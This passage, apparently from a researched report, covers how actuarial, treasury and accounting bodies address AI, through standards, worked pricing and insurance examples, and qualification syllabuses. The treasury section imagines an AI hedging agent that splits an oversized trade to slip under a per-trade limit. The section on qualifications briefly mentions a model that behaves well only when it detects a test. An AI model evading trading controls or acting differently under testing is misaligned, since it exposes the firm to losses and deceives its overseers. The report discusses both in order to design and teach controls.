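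In October 2025 the FRC also revised its proportionality guidance, adding general insurance pricing examples. According to *FRC updates proportionality guidance for actuaries* (2025), these illustrate "streamlined documentation and communication" for work under tight time constraints. An insurer that changes its prices every week would struggle to write a long report each time. But pricing models affect customers directly, so even a short record should explain what changed and who approved it.

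### The IFoA's guidance and 2024 review

The IFoA published non-mandatory guidance on ethics in data science in February 2021. Its 2024 thematic review considered how members were using data science and AI. The *Data science review report* identified continuing opportunities for actuaries, but concluded that they would need more training and evolving standards to remain competitive, whether they built AI systems or used them. It also warned that keeping guidance relevant and proportionate would be hard as uses of AI grew.

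In its *Regulatory response to data science review*, the IFoA's Regulatory Board pointed to existing rules in the Actuaries' Code, the IFoA's code of ethics, and in APS X2, a standard that requires members to consider whether someone else should review their work. Both apply to actuaries who use AI, although neither was written for it.

The main published result since then is the FRC's model guidance. The IFoA has also set up an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Practice Board. The IFoA's president said in Actuarial Post's *Uncomfortable tensions in Gen AI era must be confronted* that the board is exploring how AI is changing actuarial work and what the profession needs to do. The IFoA does not appear to have introduced a binding rule specific to AI. The 2024 findings are now a poor guide to practice because the models available to actuaries have improved so much.

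### American standards and Canadian amendments

The Actuarial Standards Board writes the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs) that American actuaries follow. The profession's code of conduct makes these standards binding, but an actuary may depart from an ASOP if they disclose and justify the departure.

ASOP 56, on modelling, requires actuaries to consider whether a model suits its intended purpose and to take reasonable steps to limit the risk of relying on it. It is more permissive than the British rule on vendors' models. Under ASOP 56, an actuary who can learn little about a vendor's model should try to gain a basic understanding of it and disclose how much they relied on it, while the British rule might require them to stop using it.

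Under ASOP 23, on data quality, actuaries should generally review their data for reasonableness and consistency, but need not audit them. They can review the claims records they give a language model, but not the vast amount of text the developer trained it on. ASOP 41, on communication, requires an actuarial report to be clear enough for another qualified actuary to appraise the work. If a language model helped to choose the assumptions, a careful actuary would probably keep the prompts and note the model's version, because the same question may get a different answer later.

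The American Academy of Actuaries explains how these duties apply to generative AI in *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*. Its *Professionalism in the Age of AI* acknowledges that actuaries may not know how a model works, what data trained it or what biases it has, but says that "professionalism requirements have not changed". This keeps responsibility with the actuary but gives little help in deciding how many of a chatbot's answers to check.

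Canada has gone further towards changing its binding standards. In May 2026 the Canadian Institute of Actuaries (CIA) published a notice of intent, *Review of the Standards of Practice*, about amendments on the use of AI. A separate CIA group is working on bias. Insurance Portal's *Actuaries asked to comment on bias considerations* reports that the standards board plans to publish draft rules on bias by 31 January 2027 and bring them into force by 1 May.

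Simon Curtis, a member of the group drafting Canada's new rules on bias, told Insurance Portal that the group had seen nothing to suggest the rules should "materially change actuarial practice". He said the current standards basically tell actuaries to keep their best estimates free of bias. More explicit rules could still help a disciplinary panel decide whether an actuary had properly checked for bias.

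### European and Australian work

European actuaries have focused on explaining models. The Actuarial Association of Europe's discussion paper, *What should an actuary know about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes several of the techniques in the FRC's example, and the FRC refers readers to it. In The European Actuary's *Addressing AI risk in the industry* (2026), an interviewee calls the profession's principles sound but insufficient on their own, and says actuaries should keep strengthening their standards as AI creates new problems.

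EU actuaries also have to consider the AI Act, which classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risks and set prices for individual life and health insurance customers. This category does not include motor insurance, so a motor pricing model and a life pricing model built in the same way can face different legal duties.

The Australian guidance gives more detail on customers who disagree with an automated decision. In August 2026, the Actuaries Institute, Australia's professional body, published *Considerations for AI adoption*, a technical paper that applies the AI6, a set of six practices from the government's National AI Centre. On its *Data Science and AI* page, the institute suggests that an insurer could make it easy for claimants to request a human review, set deadlines for replying and record which decisions people contest. If a system keeps flagging claims from vulnerable customers,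 the insurer should examine the system as well as correct the individual cases.

These records could reveal problems that testing missed. But people who struggle with forms or English may be the least likely to complain, so a low number of complaints from a group does not prove that the system treats that group well.

The institute's list of *Data Science and AI Professional Standards and Guidance* includes a December 2022 information note on AI and discrimination in insurance pricing. The only professional standard on the list covers continuing training, so in Australia, too, the detailed advice on AI is not binding.

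### A machine-learned pricing model

Suppose a British motor insurer wants to replace its GLM with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines hundreds of small decision trees. It also wants to use data from a phone app that records when customers drive. The following steps, which an actuary might take, draw on the FRC's examples and the IAA's papers. The figures are invented.

The actuary first writes down why each new input should affect claims. Driving at night plausibly causes more accidents because drivers are tired and see less. Nurses and cleaners who work late shifts also drive at night, so the actuary notes a risk that the model will lead the insurer to charge people for their occupation. The data card records that app users are younger than the insurer's other customers. The model card states that the insurer should use the model only for private cars, not taxis or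 vans.

Next, the actuary tests the model for bias on 20,000 policies that were not in its training data. The insurer does not know its customers' ethnicity. The FRC suggests that actuaries consider a suitable proxy when they lack data on a group, so the actuary uses census data to separate neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority populations (group B) from the rest (group A).

| | Group A | Group B | All |
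|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Actual claims per policy | £400 | £500 | £420 |
| Predicted claims per policy | £385 | £560 | £420 |

The model is exactly right on average, but it overestimates group B's claims by 12%. Each customer in group B would pay about £60 too much, and each customer in group A £15 too little. An actuary who checked only the last column would miss both errors.

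The £60 gap might still be due to chance, because most drivers claim nothing and a few claim a great deal. If the standard deviation of claims is £2,500 per policy, group B's average has a standard error of about £40, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least £60 about one time in eight. With 16,000 group B policies, the standard error would fall to £20, and chance would be a poor explanation. The actuary should therefore test more policies before concluding whether the model is biased.

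If the gap is real, the actuary could remove some inputs, change the model or adjust its output. The FRC also allows actuaries to accept a difference, but they should record why. Even after a perfect correction, group B's predicted claims would be £100 higher than group A's, because its actual claims were £100 higher. TAS 100 treats bias as disproportionate weight or systematic error. This difference is neither, but it may still be unfair or unlawful. The FRC says the actuary should report such differences to the committee that approves the pricing, which has to consider the Equality Act 2010 and the insurer's regulatory duty to seek good outcomes for customers.

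The actuary tests stability by retraining the model on a different sample and with different settings. The average premium barely changes, but one customer in twelve now gets a quote at least 10% higher or lower. The FRC's stability example concerns national mortality rates, where similar overall results might be reassuring. In pricing, each customer pays their own premium, so the actuary should also check how much individual quotes change.

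The actuary also tests the model on unusual cases. Models built from decision trees generally can't extend a trend beyond their training data. If the most expensive car in the data was worth £80,000, the model will price a £200,000 car as if it were worth about £80,000. Under TAS 100, actuaries should consider whether a model takes enough account of outliers. Here the simplest solution is to refer applications for very expensive cars to a human underwriter.

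The IAA and the FRC differ slightly on whether a model must be reproducible. The IAA thinks one should be able to replicate the results of a fully transparent model. In the FRC's mortality example, the actuary decides that TAS 100 does not require keeping enough records to retrain an identical model. A motor insurer would be sensible to store every version of the model, so that it can reconstruct a quote if a customer complains a year later.

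Finally, the actuary reports to the pricing committee, whose members include the senior manager responsible for pricing. The report has to explain the model in terms they understand, including its limitations and the differences between groups. Because few of them know machine learning, the actuary might arrange training first and have a pricing expert and a machine learning expert review the work. The committee then records its approval.

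A model that keeps learning after approval complicates this last step. The IAA wants a documented sign-off before every update, which seems impossible if the model updates itself overnight. The FRC instead describes a claims model that may update itself within limits. The actuary sets an acceptable range for its output and the conditions for stopping the updates, and keeps records so that the insurer can restore an earlier version.

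The FRC's approach is more practical, but it carries a danger in pricing. If the model overcharges a group, many of those customers will switch to other insurers. The insurer then gets less data about the group, and the model may never correct its prices. The insurer could limit this risk by requiring human approval for updates that raise a group's prices by more than a few per cent.

### Insuring losses caused by AI

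Actuaries may also have to price insurance against other people's AI failures. For example, an accounting firm might want cover in case its AI agent files thousands of incorrect tax returns. There appears to be no actuarial standard specific to this kind of insurance. Actuarial bodies have mostly explained why such losses are hard to assess, and have published little on how to set a premium.

It can be difficult to work out who caused a loss. An article in the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *AI Bulletin* (2026) describes an agent that calls three language models, two computer vision systems and a risk assessment service, all from different vendors, and produces a flawed prediction. If nobody logged the versions and responses in enough detail, investigators may be unable to tell which part failed. An insurer could then pay a claim without knowing whether it can recover the money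 from a vendor, or whether the same fault will produce more claims. The version logs that the IAA recommends would help, and an insurer could make them a condition of cover.

Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 500 firms for a year and receives no AI claims. The true claim rate could still be as high as about 0.6% a year, at 95% confidence. If the average claim costs £1 million, the premium needed to cover claims could be from almost nothing to £6,000 per firm. Waiting for more data may not help much, because by then the firms will be using different models for different tasks.

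Insurers have handled thin data before by borrowing figures from similar kinds of insurance, asking experts and working through scenarios. Claims against professionals and losses from cyberattacks are obvious comparisons for losses caused by AI. Liu and Young link the growing use of AI in insurance with increased cyber threats and concerns about trust in *Insights*, an article in the Society of Actuaries' magazine. But an AI agent can cause a loss when everyone is using it as intended, and cyber claims may be a poor guide to how often this happens because they usually involve an attacker.

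The hardest problem is that many losses could share one cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed £20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every firm claim. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but about once a century the insurer has to pay £1 billion. Selling more policies makes that loss larger if the new customers use the same model.

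UK and EU solvency rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but a one-in-200-year loss. An insurer that treated the claims as independent might hold about £20 million when it needed close to £1 billion. The IAA warns that a few vendors may supply most generative AI models, but it discusses this as an operational risk to organisations that use the models, not as a problem for their insurers.

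An actuary could start by recording which models each customer depends on, then estimate the cost if any one model failed. This may be difficult when a customer buys software without knowing which model it uses. The insurer could also cap its total payout from a single fault. It could afford to offer the cover with a £100 million cap, but each firm in the example would recover only a tenth of its loss.

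## Treasury bodies' codes, courses and guidance on AI

Corporate treasurers move a company's money, whereas auditors and actuaries mostly produce opinions and estimates that other people read before they act. Treasurers manage the company's bank accounts, release its payments and arrange its loans. They also make trades, called hedges, that protect the company against changes in exchange rates or interest rates. If an AI tool enters the wrong bank details or adds a zero to a trade, the company may lose the money before anyone reviews the mistake.

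Even a tool that only makes forecasts can cost money within days. Suppose a model predicts that a retailer will have £30 million on Friday, so the treasurer locks £25 million in a three-month deposit and leaves £5 million for wages. If the retailer has only £28 million on Friday, it must borrow £2 million at short notice to pay its staff.

No treasury body appears to have a binding rule specific to AI. The British and American bodies' codes of conduct cover AI only through general duties, though the bodies discuss AI by name in courses, surveys and non-binding guidance.

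### What binds treasurers

*The Ethical Code* of the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) requires members and students to act with integrity, make independent judgements, protect confidential information and work with "reasonable care and skill". It does not mention AI or any other technology, but these duties would cover some misuse of AI. For example, a member who borrows £50 million because of an untested AI forecast may have failed to take reasonable care.

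The Association of Corporate Treasurers' (ACT) ethical code has no date, but several of its paragraphs match the January 2013 edition almost word for word. In May 2026, the ACT's web page *The Ethical Code and Disciplinary Rules* still directed members to the code. Under the code, members must follow the rules of any other professional body they belong to, so a treasurer who is also a chartered accountant must apply a code based on IESBA's when using AI.

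Anyone can complain to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) about a member. Under the ACT's *Disciplinary Rules* (2024), an investigator reports to a case examiner, who can impose a sanction in a clear case or send a disputed one to a panel with at least one lay member. The maximum fine is £1,000, though the member may also have to pay the ACT's costs. The ACT can suspend a member for up to three years or expel them, and it normally publishes the member's name. The publicity may do more harm than the fine, but an expelled member can still work as a treasurer.

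The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) has even shorter rules for holders of its American treasury credential. The *AFP Standards of Ethical Conduct* require them to keep up their knowledge and skill, protect confidential information and act honestly. The standards do not mention AI either. Under the version for its financial planning credential, the AFP may revoke the credential of holders who violate the standards.

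European rules seem equally general. The Irish Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Code of Conduct* requires care, diligence and competence, and the association's committee can act against members who break it. The European Association of Corporate Treasurers (EACT), a group of national associations, supported a voluntary set of principles for currency trading in *The EACT welcomes the adoption of the Global FX Code of Conduct*. Neither the EACT nor the International Group of Treasury Associations appears to have issued a binding rule on AI.

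### Courses and sponsored advice

The Association of Corporate Treasurers' outline of its 2026 qualifications does not mention AI. The outline lists five compulsory units for the Certificate in Treasury, one of which covers technology, governance and ethics.

The Association of Corporate Treasurers ran a half-day online course, *AI for Corporate Treasury*, in October 2026 with Zanders, a treasury consultancy. Topics included cash forecasting, AI agents and the privacy and operational risks of an AI project. Members paid £445 plus tax. The course presented uses of AI but involved no hands-on work, so it could help treasurers ask vendors better questions but would not prepare them to test an agent.

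The AFP's free "Agent Finance Lab", described in *Upskill, Reskill and Grow Your Career with Continuous Learning*, teaches finance staff to build an AI agent, coordinate several agents and then govern them. In April 2026 the AFP launched an eight-hour certificate in which students draft a sheet of ethics and risk controls, according to *AFP Launches No Code AI for Finance Certificate to Upskill Finance Teams* (2026). Credential holders can count the certificate towards their continuing education, but they can choose other subjects instead.

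The AFP's main written guidance on AI is *AI-Ready Treasury*, a 2026 guide that the bank Wells Fargo paid for, as the AFP discloses on the download page. In the guide's *Conclusion*, Voizey advises treasurers to consider which decisions they can automate, where a person must authorise them and how to control the process. This is sensible, but treasurers still have to work out which decisions need a person's approval. The consultancy EY gives more definite advice in *AI treasury transformation*. It says that agents should only make recommendations at first, and that companies should set up approval workflows and audit logs before giving the agents more to do. Both Wells Fargo and EY sell services to treasury departments, so they have an interest in persuading treasurers to adopt AI.

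### How many treasurers use AI

Treasurers seem less enthusiastic than the sponsors. In July 2026 they told the Association of Corporate Treasurers that they were still looking for "compelling use cases" and that the cost of using AI had made the search harder (*Are you up to date with treasury matters?*, 2026).

Estimates of AI adoption depend on what surveys ask. In the Association for Financial Professionals' (AFP) 2025 benchmarking survey, a quarter of respondents had implemented AI to some extent and another 39% expected to within a couple of years. Half of the adopters could not assess whether AI had made them more efficient, according to the AFP's *Managing the risks of AI implementation*. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100 companies in which the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich asked about core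 functions such as forecasting and fraud detection. Fewer than 10% of treasury teams used AI for these functions, and half had not started using AI at all.

Agents are rarer still. NeuGroup, a network for treasurers, found in *AI Moves Up Treasury's 2026 Priority List* that relatively few companies had agents in place, though a growing share were exploring them. These figures may be too low, because models have improved a great deal since. In October, the ACT was still inviting responses to its 2026 survey on its home page, and it does not appear to have published the results by early December.

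### Fraudsters who use AI

Companies face risks from AI even if their treasurers never use it. A criminal can use a language model to write a flawless email in the style of a supplier, or clone a chief executive's voice to ask for an urgent payment. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026), a banker recalls a convincing email that demanded immediate payment and appeared to come from a boss who was sitting in the same meeting as the recipient.

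The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) found that 76% of organisations had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025, most often through email. It drew on a January 2026 survey of 465 treasury practitioners in the US. Of the organisations that experienced fraud, only 7% reported a deepfake attempt. That figure probably understates the role of AI, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email. About 20% recovered none of the money they lost.

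Of the companies surveyed, 94% checked payment requests by calling the payee on a number from official records, and 94% required a senior manager to approve payments above a certain amount. More respondents considered the call very effective (63%) than senior approval (52%). One likely reason is that the call brings in new information, while the senior manager may be looking at the same forged invoice as everyone else.

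A call to confirm bank details works only if the number is genuine. At one company in the survey, staff rang the number in a fraudster's email and accepted the new bank details as confirmed. The company lost no money because its system failed to update the details and the fraudster's account could not accept a later wire transfer.

AI may also help to catch fraud, but only 17% of organisations used it for this. An AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments would also give criminals a new target, since they could write emails to mislead it.

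### An AI agent that hedges a currency

*AI-Ready Treasury*, from the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), says agentic AI could automate both the decision to hedge a currency exposure and the trade. Nasdaq may already do something similar. A treasury recruiter quoted in the AFP's *AI Strategy* said that Nasdaq's bots read its balance sheet daily and execute currency trades, finishing in 20 minutes a job that used to take days. The account is second-hand, and the bots may simply follow fixed rules.

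In an invented example, a British manufacturer will receive $12 million from an American customer in three months. At $1.25 to the pound, this is worth £9.6 million. If the dollar weakens to $1.35, the manufacturer will get only £8.9 million. It can reduce this risk with a forward contract, in which it agrees today to sell the dollars to a bank in three months at a fixed rate, in this case also $1.25.

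The company's policy is to hedge 75% of what it expects to receive, and the company gives an AI agent access to its sales records and trading platform. The company expects $12 million, so the agent should sell $9 million. But the agent counts the same sale twice because it appears in both the order book and the ledger, so it calculates that $24 million is coming and proposes to sell $18 million.

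If the trade goes through, the company will have promised the bank $6 million more than it will receive. If the dollar then strengthens to $1.15 to the pound, the company will pay £5.2 million for the extra dollars and get only £4.8 million for them from the bank, losing about £417,000 on a trade meant to reduce its risk.

A company's treasury policy normally limits what its dealers may trade, and the company can apply the same limits to an agent. If no single trade may exceed $10 million, the platform will reject the $18 million sale. But the agent might then split it into two trades of $9 million, so the company also needs a limit on the total. With a total limit of $15 million, the first trade would go through and the second would fail, which by luck would leave the company with exactly the right hedge.

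The platform or the bank should enforce these limits, because an agent that misreads the sales records may also misread its instructions. A rule against hedging more than 80% of expected receipts would not help if the agent supplied the figure for expected receipts. If its figure were $24 million, it would calculate that an $18 million hedge covered only 75% and place the hedge.

Under separation of duties, the person who makes a trade should not also confirm it with the bank and record it in the accounts. If one AI agent does all three jobs, nobody may notice an error until the contract falls due. Having another agent confirm the trade may not help much if it uses the same model and data. The bank's confirmation can show that the company sold $18 million as the agent intended, but not that the agent should have sold $9 million. Somebody needs to work out the expected receipts separately,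 using the customer's contract.

Many companies require two approvals for a large trade, a control known as dual authorisation. If an AI agent has its own login, the software might count its proposal as the first approval and a person's click as the second. The policy should therefore require approval from two people. Both also need to see the contract behind the proposal, or they may approve the agent's mistake. To save time, the company could let the agent make small trades alone, up to a daily total small enough that the company could afford any errors.

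| Safeguard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Limits on each trade and on the total | Company policy, and the company's instructions to its banks |
| Separate people or systems to trade, confirm and record | Company policy |
| Approval by two people | Company policy, and the settings on the trading platform |
| Reasonable care in setting up and supervising the agent | The ACT's code, if the treasurer is a member |
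| Independent judgement in choosing a bank | The ACT's code, for members, and often company policy |
| Deciding what checks to make before relying on the agent's output | A code based on IESBA's, if the treasurer is an accountant |

The safeguards most likely to stop the bad trade all come from the company. The ACT's code might matter afterwards, if somebody complained that the treasurer had been careless, but its rule on choosing banks could apply earlier. If a bank supplied the agent for free and the agent kept sending trades to that bank, a member would have to question whether the choice of bank was still independent.

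### Why the rules are so thin

One possible reason is that treasury is not a licensed activity, so a strict rule on AI might just persuade some members to leave.

Treasurers don't need a licence, which explains why enforcement is weak better than it explains why the codes don't mention AI. Accountants who prepare budgets inside companies don't need a licence for that work either, yet the IESBA Code sets out what they should consider before they rely on a tool's output. The ACT has no power to license treasurers, but it wrote specific rules on hospitality and could add a paragraph on AI just as easily.

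A second reason is that companies already have controls over payments and trades. Much of the work of adapting these controls to AI takes place outside the treasury bodies. AICPA & CIMA, which represents American accountants and management accountants worldwide, promotes a publication that applies COSO's widely used internal control framework to generative AI. The publication includes templates for listing a company's uses of AI and assessing the risks. Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of British listed companies are also expected to report on whether their most important controls work. The ACT drew members' attention to this provision in August.

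This is the stronger explanation, because limits and approvals can stop a bad trade before it happens, while a disciplinary panel can only punish someone afterwards. But approvals don't always prevent losses. One respondent to the AFP's fraud survey described how a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "with all approval steps". Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion that experienced fraud, 66% lost money, even though large companies tend to have better controls. The survey cannot show how many more would have lost money without those controls.

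Company controls also depend on people who may want to loosen them. A finance director impressed by six months of good trades might tell the treasurer to let the AI agent approve its own hedges, and may have the authority to change the policy. If the ACT's code barred members from letting an AI system approve its own trades, the treasurer would have a professional reason to refuse, although the finance director could still give the job to someone who had never joined the ACT.

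## AI in accounting and actuarial qualifications

Accountants and actuaries generally have to pass exams before they can join a professional body, whereas treasurers can choose whether to take their associations' courses on AI. The exam syllabus therefore works as a standard, because it fixes what every new member must know. It consists mainly of learning outcomes, which describe what a candidate should be able to do. The verb in each outcome determines how demanding it is. For example, a candidate can "explain" the limitations of language models by reciting a list, but has to find mistakes in a model's output to "evaluate" it.

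In 2024, ACCA had about 247,000 members and 526,000 students. When ACCA adds AI to its exams, students have to learn about it, but the members who supervise them do not. The change also takes years to reach the membership. ICAEW trainees normally take three to five years to complete their work experience, so someone who starts in autumn 2027 will probably qualify between 2030 and 2032.

### The International Education Standards

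IFAC requires its member accountancy bodies to take steps to adopt the International Education Standards (IESs) as well as the IESBA Code. The eight IESs cover entry to training, technical knowledge, professional skills, ethics, work experience, assessment, continuing professional development (CPD) and the competence of partners who lead audits.

IES 2, on technical knowledge, requires trainees to study information and communications technology. Under a revision that took effect in 2021, new accountants should be able to use technology to analyse data, explain how it helps an organisation manage risk, and judge whether the controls over it are adequate. These outcomes are broad enough to cover AI, but a professional body could probably also meet them with a course on spreadsheets and accounting software. How much trainees learn about AI therefore depends mostly on the body they join.

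### ACCA's compulsory module

ACCA is redesigning its qualification, with the first new exams in 2027. ACCA's *Digital Tech and Innovation* (2026) is the draft syllabus for a compulsory module at the second of three levels. In its unit on AI, students assess the "capabilities and limitations" of current large language models and ways to use them in accounting work. They also analyse what more capable models would mean for the profession. Because the syllabus refers to "current" models, teachers should be able to update their material without waiting for a new one.

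Students with relevant degrees may be exempt from every exam at the first two levels, but ACCA allows no exemptions from this module. It says the area is new and all students need the knowledge. The module also has no regional variants.

Only four of the syllabus's 98 learning outcomes are in the AI unit, while 17 are in the unit on programming in Python and SQL, a language for searching databases. AI models can now write most of the code that such a course teaches, so the outcomes on testing code may prove more useful than those on writing it.

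In a separate unit on governance and ethics, students assess how bias can affect data science, explain what documentation a model needs, and design audit trails (records that let someone reconstruct what a system did). These skills would help an accountant whose company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers, although the syllabus does not mention agents.

Students who want more can take Data Science Professional, a new exam at the final level. It covers how to design and evaluate models, assess the risks to them and recommend suitable governance. But ACCA requires students to take only one of five optional exams, and another of these is on audit. A student who plans to become an auditor will probably choose the audit exam and may miss the one most relevant to auditing a bank's loan model.

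Some students will meet the subject sooner, in the current qualification. From September 2026, one question in the optional Advanced Performance Management exam must come from the part of the syllabus on data science and technology. According to Clarke's *ACCA APM September 2026*, a guide from a tuition provider, the question is worth 25 marks and may cover data analytics, AI or information systems. A student could therefore sit the exam without having to write about AI.

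### ICAEW, CIMA and the US CPA exam

ICAEW is replacing its qualification in stages. It launched the first level in September 2025, according to ICAEW's *Transitional arrangements*. PQ Magazine's *Next Gen ACA is here* gives March 2026 as the start of the second level and July 2027 as the start of the final level.

ICAEW's *ACA Syllabus Handbook* (2026) mentions AI in the learning outcomes for the Technical Case Study, a four-hour exam at the final level. Candidates are expected to "understand the impact" on financial reporting and audit of businesses using developing technologies, including AI and machine learning. They may also have to evaluate new uses of technology in auditing, with AI as one of four examples.

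Technology, ethics, sustainability, digital skills and professional scepticism together account for 10–25% of the marks. If the examiners divided these marks equally, technology would get 2–5% of the total, and AI would get only part of that.

The outcomes for several earlier-level exams are more general. In the first-level assurance exam, candidates may have to identify the risk of "overdependence on IT", which is a reasonable introduction to automation bias. In a second-level exam, ICAEW lists "technological advances" among the risks candidates should consider when planning an engagement.

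Candidates also learn about AI indirectly, through the rules they have to study. ICAEW's *Next Generation ACA Syllabus Handbook* (2026) requires Technical Case Study candidates to know the IESBA Code and ICAEW's own code thoroughly, so they should know the rule on relying on a tool's output. But the handbook's list of audit standards and guidance for the 2027 exams does not include the FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI. The FRC published that guidance less than a month before ICAEW produced the handbook, so ICAEW may add it at the next annual update.

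The handbook's introduction also needs updating. ICAEW tells students there that technology tools "cannot replicate human intelligence, critical thinking and quality decision making". If that were true, professional bodies would have much less reason to worry about candidates using chatbots to answer exam questions.

The Chartered Institute of Management Accountants (CIMA), whose members mostly work inside companies, moved faster, adding questions on generative AI to E3, its final-level strategy exam, from January 2026 and to the final case study from May. PQ Magazine's *CIMA syllabus updates for GenAI* quotes CIMA as calling the need for these skills "critical".

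CIMA added material on AI under existing learning outcomes rather than creating new ones, according to *New CIMA Syllabus*, a guide by the tuition provider Astranti. This spared students the disruption of a new syllabus, but the outcomes alone do not show how much they need to know about AI. AICPA & CIMA emphasise simulations of finance jobs in the case studies, which could be a good way to test whether a candidate would rely too heavily on a chatbot.

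In the United States, aspiring certified public accountants (CPAs) take the Uniform CPA Examination, which since January 2024 has consisted of three core sections and one that the candidate chooses. One of the choices, Information Systems and Controls, covers data management, security and reports on controls at outside service providers. These subjects are useful for checking an AI vendor, but a candidate can qualify without taking the section.

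### Actuarial exams

Actuarial students have studied machine learning for longer. The IFoA added it to CS2, an exam on statistics and risk modelling, in 2019. Students must be able to "explain and apply elementary principles of machine learning", including the difference between supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, such as past claims and their cost, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns in data without known answers.

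The two main American bodies introduced similar material in 2018. The Society of Actuaries, which mainly trains life, health and pension actuaries, has an exam called Predictive Analytics in which candidates build models and explain the results. The Casualty Actuarial Society, whose members work mostly in property and motor insurance, covers statistical learning in Modern Actuarial Statistics II.

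These exams give actuaries a better grounding in how models fail than most accountants get. Students learn, for example, that a model can fit past claims almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly, because it has fitted random variation in the old data. They test for this by holding back some of the data and checking the model's predictions against it. A newly qualified actuary should therefore be able to test a machine-learning pricing model, though not necessarily a language model.

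### Using, understanding and governing AI

The outcomes fall into three groups: using AI tools, understanding how models work and fail, and governing or assuring AI. The table gives the main emphasis of each exam or module, though most cover more than one group.

| Exam or module | Level | Relevant content | Start | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA, Digital Tech and Innovation | Second of three | Language models, data science, programming, governance | 2027 | Using |
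| ACCA, Data Science Professional (optional) | Final | Designing, evaluating and governing models | September 2027 | Using |
| ICAEW, Technical Case Study | Final | Effects of AI on reporting and audit | July 2027 | Assuring |
| CIMA, E3 and Strategic Case Study | Final | Generative AI in business | January and May 2026 | Using |
| US CPA, Information Systems and Controls (optional) | Chosen section | Controls over information systems in general | January 2024 | Assuring |
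| IFoA, CS2 | Early | Principles of machine learning | 2019 | Understanding |
| Society of Actuaries, Predictive Analytics | Early | Building and explaining predictive models | 2018 | Understanding |
| Casualty Actuarial Society, Modern Actuarial Statistics II | Early | Statistical learning | 2018 | Understanding |

Overall, the accountants' syllabuses focus mainly on using AI, while the actuaries' focus mainly on understanding it. In ACCA's module, the units on programming and accounting applications together have 29 learning outcomes, while the unit on governance has seven. ICAEW puts more weight on checking systems, but its outcomes that name AI mostly concern its effects.

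ACCA covers model evaluation in the sense of measuring how well a model predicts numbers. Suppose a model forecasts monthly sales of £90,000, £110,000 and £130,000, and the company sells £100,000 each month. The forecasts are wrong by £10,000, £10,000 and £30,000, or about £17,000 on average, and a manager can decide whether that is good enough. An average error is much less useful for judging an AI summary of a lease, where one omission may matter more than everything else.

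Neither ACCA's module nor ICAEW's Technical Case Study mentions AI agents or deception by models. Omitting agents is the more urgent problem because firms are already adopting them. Both bodies teach professional scepticism, and trainee auditors learn that managers may lie to them and that data may be biased. But a student could easily conclude that software makes only unintentional mistakes, and would then be poorly prepared to question a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

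### Cheating with AI

AI has also changed how ACCA holds its exams. ACCA introduced remote exams, invigilated over the internet, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In autumn 2025 it emailed students to say that it would withdraw them from March 2026, except where it had no exam centre, according to PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025). Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) adds that candidates with medical needs may also qualify for an exception.

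Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were advancing faster than the safeguards against them. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* also reports a student's account of a friend who photographed exam questions and gave them to a chatbot. The account is second-hand, and ACCA's stated reasons don't show how common such cheating was. Still, the method needs only a phone and a few seconds out of the camera's view, so ACCA's decision to end online exams seems sensible.

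Exams held in halls are harder to attend for candidates who live far from one or care for children, and the halls guard against cheating only in the exams themselves. ACCA's new compulsory modules are online courses with their own assessments, so a student might get a chatbot to complete the module on AI unless ACCA supervises the assessments closely. ACCA also plans to let students replace up to six of their 36 months of work experience with simulated experience in optional online modules. It has not set a date for this, and the simulated months will not count towards the UK audit qualification.

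Students taking ICAEW's final exams receive information about a fictional company in advance, research it, and may take their notes into the exam. An AI model could do much of that research. This may be acceptable, since accountants will prepare for meetings in the same way, but it makes the notes weaker evidence of what the student can do.

Examiners can test whether candidates can supervise AI even if chatbots are kept out of the exam hall. They could hand out a contract and an AI-written summary with three planted errors, ask candidates to find the errors, and fail those who trusted the summary.

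### Members who have already qualified

Existing members learn about AI mainly through CPD. Under IES 7, professional bodies must require members to keep up their training and record it, but members usually have a wide choice of subjects. ICAEW sets minimum hours and requires some ethics training each year. Neither ICAEW nor ACCA appears to require all members to study AI.

The professional bodies do offer courses. ICAEW has created a large e-learning programme on generative AI, with help from GenFinance.AI, a firm that helps finance teams adopt the technology and so has an interest in promoting it.

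ACCA offers its members the Certificate in Ethical Artificial Intelligence from the Chartered Institute for Securities & Investment (CISI), a professional body for finance professionals. ACCA's AI experts contributed content to the certificate, which CISI launched in November 2023 as part of an initiative by Michael Mainelli, then Lord Mayor of London. In the same month, BCS (2023), the professional body for IT, published the syllabus for a more technical counterpart, the Foundation Certificate in the Ethical Build of AI.

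By mid-2024, more than 3,500 professionals had registered for the CISI certificate. Even if all were ACCA members, they would be only about 1.4% of its membership, and some may not have finished the course. People who volunteer for a course on AI ethics may also need it less than those who don't.

No published study appears to test how well members of these bodies use or assess AI. In ICAEW's 2025 member research, more than half of the chartered accountants surveyed regarded technology, automation and generative AI as the profession's main opportunity and challenge, but this measures their opinions rather than their skill. A professional body could learn more by giving a few hundred members the same contract and faulty summary as its students and counting the errors they found.

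## Independent assurance of AI systems and their developers

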